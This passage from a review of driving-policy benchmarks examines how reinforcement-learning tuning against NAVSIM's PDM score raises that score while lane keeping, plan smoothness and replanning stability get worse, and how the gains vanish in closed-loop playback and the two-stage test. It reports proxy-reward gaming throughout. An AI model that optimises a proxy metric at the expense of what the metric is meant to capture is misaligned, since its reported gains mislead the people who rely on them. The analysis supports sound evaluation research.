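Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting extra points for collisions and for leaving the road, in two stages of training. Neither change raised the PDM score. One reduced the scenes with a collision fault from 204 to 201 but increased the scenes in which the car left the road from 497 to 522.

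### Changes that the PDM score doesn't measure

Zhu and colleagues compared several policies before and after optimisation, and measured aspects of driving outside the PDM score. The table shows the five comparisons between imitation and reinforcement learning, with all figures except jitter out of 100:

| Policy | PDM score | Extended PDM score | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Heading jitter (radians) |
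|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 99.3 → 98.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | 86.9 → 90.3 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 99.6 → 99.5 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 99.4 → 98.5 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 96.7 → 98.2 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

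A plan fails the lane-keeping check if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre line of its route for about 2 seconds, not counting time in intersections. Heading jitter measures how sharply the planned turning changes from one half-second to the next, summed over the plan.

All five policies improved on the PDM score, but four got worse at lane keeping. Both versions of ReCogDrive kept only about half of their gain under the extended score. DiffusionDrive's 0.3-point gain under the extended score is too small to distinguish from zero, and the two released versions being compared may differ in other ways.

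NoRD is a counterexample because it improved on every measure in the table. It chooses from a fixed list of paths based on human driving, which may have kept it from choosing strange plans. It also had the most room to improve. Zhu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans from 37 scenes to show that the PDM score can't detect driving on the wrong side. Both plans in a pair had the same speed profile and passed the same checks, but one took the car into lanes for oncoming traffic. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres in the wrong direction, yet the average scores differed by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers multiplied the score by the driving-direction check, as the extended version does, the wrong-way plans scored 0.80 lower.

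Adding a missing check to the score being optimized can help. TOAD keeps its network fixed and, while driving, searches for paths with a high predicted score. When it searched with the PDM score, which doesn't check driving direction, the highest-rated paths were on the wrong side of the road more often. In a version that searched with the extended score, which does include this check, compliance with driving direction improved slightly, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

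The comfort check treats all motion below its limits as equally good, and plans failed it in only 0.14% of the test cases. NAVSIM also measures comfort after the controller has followed the plan, so a rough plan can pass if the controller smooths it out. After tuning, the smaller ReCogDrive's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in its plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated car's motion. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's tuned plans removed at least 70% of their heading jitter and changed the average score by less than 0.01. The score therefore gave the policy almost no incentive to plan smoothly.

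### Making a new plan every half-second

Rough plans matter more when the policy replans repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues tested this in WorldEngine, a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves. They used 288 scenes from the NAVSIM test set that another policy had handled poorly. In each four-second test, the policy replanned every half-second while other road users repeated their recorded movements.

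They moved the car in two ways. In one, the same kind of controller and car model as in NAVSIM followed each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car exactly where the plan said it should be and gave it the planned speed. The table shows PDM scores:

| Policy | Controller: imitation → tuned | Playback: imitation → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
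| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

With the controller, tuning improved all four policies in closed-loop driving, and by more than on the ordinary test set. With playback, tuning made three of the four much worse. It raised the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 with playback, but lowered it from 66 to 27 with the controller. Earlier playback tests showed similar losses when other traffic reacted to the car.

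Qwen-Drive's plans suggest how this happens. In the earlier playback tests, 83% of the tuned policy's plans slowed the car between 0.5 and 1 second in. But a new plan replaced the old one after 0.5 seconds, before the slowdown, and usually set a higher speed than the old plan had for the same moment. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven new plans raised the speed this way, compared with one scene before tuning. In one example, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction.

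When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds, switching between the controller and playback made almost no difference to the tuned policy's score. This suggests that repeated replanning is the source of the problem, but they did not isolate which features of the plans caused it.

The playback results show that the improvement depends on how the car carries out its plans. A developer who tunes a policy with one controller and then uses another could lose the gain. Qwen-Drive had the largest loss even though its reward included closeness to the recorded human path, so a geometric term that helps in NAVSIM does not necessarily protect against such a loss. The results don't show that the tuned policies would drive worse in a real car, because a real car also has a controller and can't move exactly as planned.

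Tuning can also make a policy's driving less comfortable in closed-loop tests. Zhu and colleagues tested Plan-R1, whose reward resembles the closed-loop score in nuPlan. Reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's score from 85.5 to 88.9 with replayed traffic and from 81.0 to 87.7 with reactive traffic. Average peak forward jerk also rose, by 18% and 24% respectively, but stayed within the comfort limits in nearly all scenes.

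### How well the score predicts closed-loop driving

NAVSIM's designers had good reasons for choosing the PDM score. The usual open-loop measure was the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, which penalises safe plans that differ from the driver's and predicts closed-loop results poorly. In their tests of 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in nuPlan, the PDM score tracked closed-loop results better than nuPlan's distance-based score, both overall and within each type of planner. It also takes much less computation than a closed-loop score and always gives the same result for the same plans. The score's exact weights mattered little in their 2024 competition, where equal weights would have left the top three unchanged.

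This comparison favors the PDM score, which is a simplified version of the closed-loop score it predicts. A strong correlation shows that a four-second test can stand in for a longer one that uses similar measures, but not whether those measures capture everything people want from a driver. *NAVSIM* also warns that a high PDM score does not always mean a high closed-loop score, because other road users don't react and errors don't build up in the four-second test. It recommends testing in CARLA as well.

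Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, made that comparison from published results. They found eight methods with complete results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 means an identical order:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
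| Road area | 0.71 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.59 |
| No collision | 0.45 |

For the older distance measure, the correlation across seven methods was only −0.36 and not statistically significant. A negative correlation is expected, because smaller distances should go with better driving.

The 0.90 rank correlation is encouraging, but it depends partly on the large gap between the weakest and strongest methods. Among the five methods with the highest PDM scores, the correlation is only 0.60. The score is therefore less useful for choosing between good policies, which is how researchers often use it. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which left little difference to measure, so the low figure for that part doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

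SafeDrive shows the clearest disagreement between the benchmarks. It had the best results for collisions, road area and time-to-collision, and ranked third on the PDM score but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to overcautious driving, which CARLA penalises as too slow. This explanation is doubtful because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM but had higher driving scores. The Bench2Drive rules used for the comparison also count slow driving separately from the driving score.

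Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the methods also differed in their networks, sensors and training data, and that repeated CARLA tests of one policy can vary by about 5 points. More importantly, a correlation between different methods doesn't show what happens when researchers tune one policy to raise its score. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a proxy can track the true reward under ordinary behaviour but stop tracking it once a policy optimises the proxy. The before-and-after tests by Zhu and colleagues are better evidence of the effect of tuning.

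### The two-stage test

In the second version of NAVSIM, Cao and colleagues also tried to measure how well a policy recovers from its own errors. The first stage scores a four-second plan as before, except that other vehicles now respond to the car. The second stage starts from several places where the car might have ended up. A program renders the camera images for these places in advance from a 3D reconstruction of the recorded scene.

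Places close to the end of the policy's first plan count for most. If *E*₁ is the first-stage score, *E*₂,ⱼ is the score from starting place *j*, and *d*ⱼ is its distance from the end of the first plan, the combined score is

$$S = E_1 \sum_j w_j E_{2,j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-d_j^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/(2\sigma^2)}}$$

*CodeWAM* (2026) reports that σ² is 0.1 square metres in the released code. A starting point half a metre from the end of the plan therefore has 29% of the weight of one exactly at the end. Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and the second stage has only these two starting points. If the policy scores 0.8 from the point at the plan's end and 0 from the other, the second stage's weighted average is 0.62 and the combined score is 0.56.

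Across 83 planners in nuPlan, the two-stage score correlated with closed-loop results at 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. But Cao and colleagues left out traffic lights, lane keeping and agreement between successive plans because nuPlan could not measure them in closed-loop tests, so the comparison doesn't validate the full extended score. They also don't claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

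The artificial images don't seem to be the main reason policies do worse in the second stage. One camera-based policy scored 62.3 on real first-stage images and 61.0 on artificial versions of the same views. Its score fell to 44.2 when it started from the second-stage positions.

Most of the gains from tuning disappeared in this test. Zhu and colleagues ran it on four of their pairs:

| Policy | Two-stage score: imitation → tuned |
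|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion | 27.8 → 27.0 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | 26.3 → 25.5 |
| Qwen-Drive | 30.3 → 30.6 |
| NoRD | 17.8 → 25.7 |

Only NoRD's change was clearly different from zero. The other three policies left the road less often and made more progress after tuning, but their successive plans agreed much less. The smaller ReCogDrive's agreement score fell from 76 to 33 in the first stage. That policy had trained on the original PDM score, which doesn't measure agreement between plans.

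Cao and colleagues discourage researchers from reporting the extended score on the original test scenes without the second stage. Many still do, including Chen and colleagues in the CAR-VLA comparison. CAR-VLA scored 90.3 on those scenes and 35.0 on the official two-stage test. The official test uses harder scenes and multiplies two scores, so the difference doesn't measure how much worse the policy drives.

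The extended score has a gap too, because it ignores faults that the human driver also committed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could hide important failures. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a recorded driver in Singapore on the wrong side of the road and another in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. A policy that ran the same light would lose no points for it.
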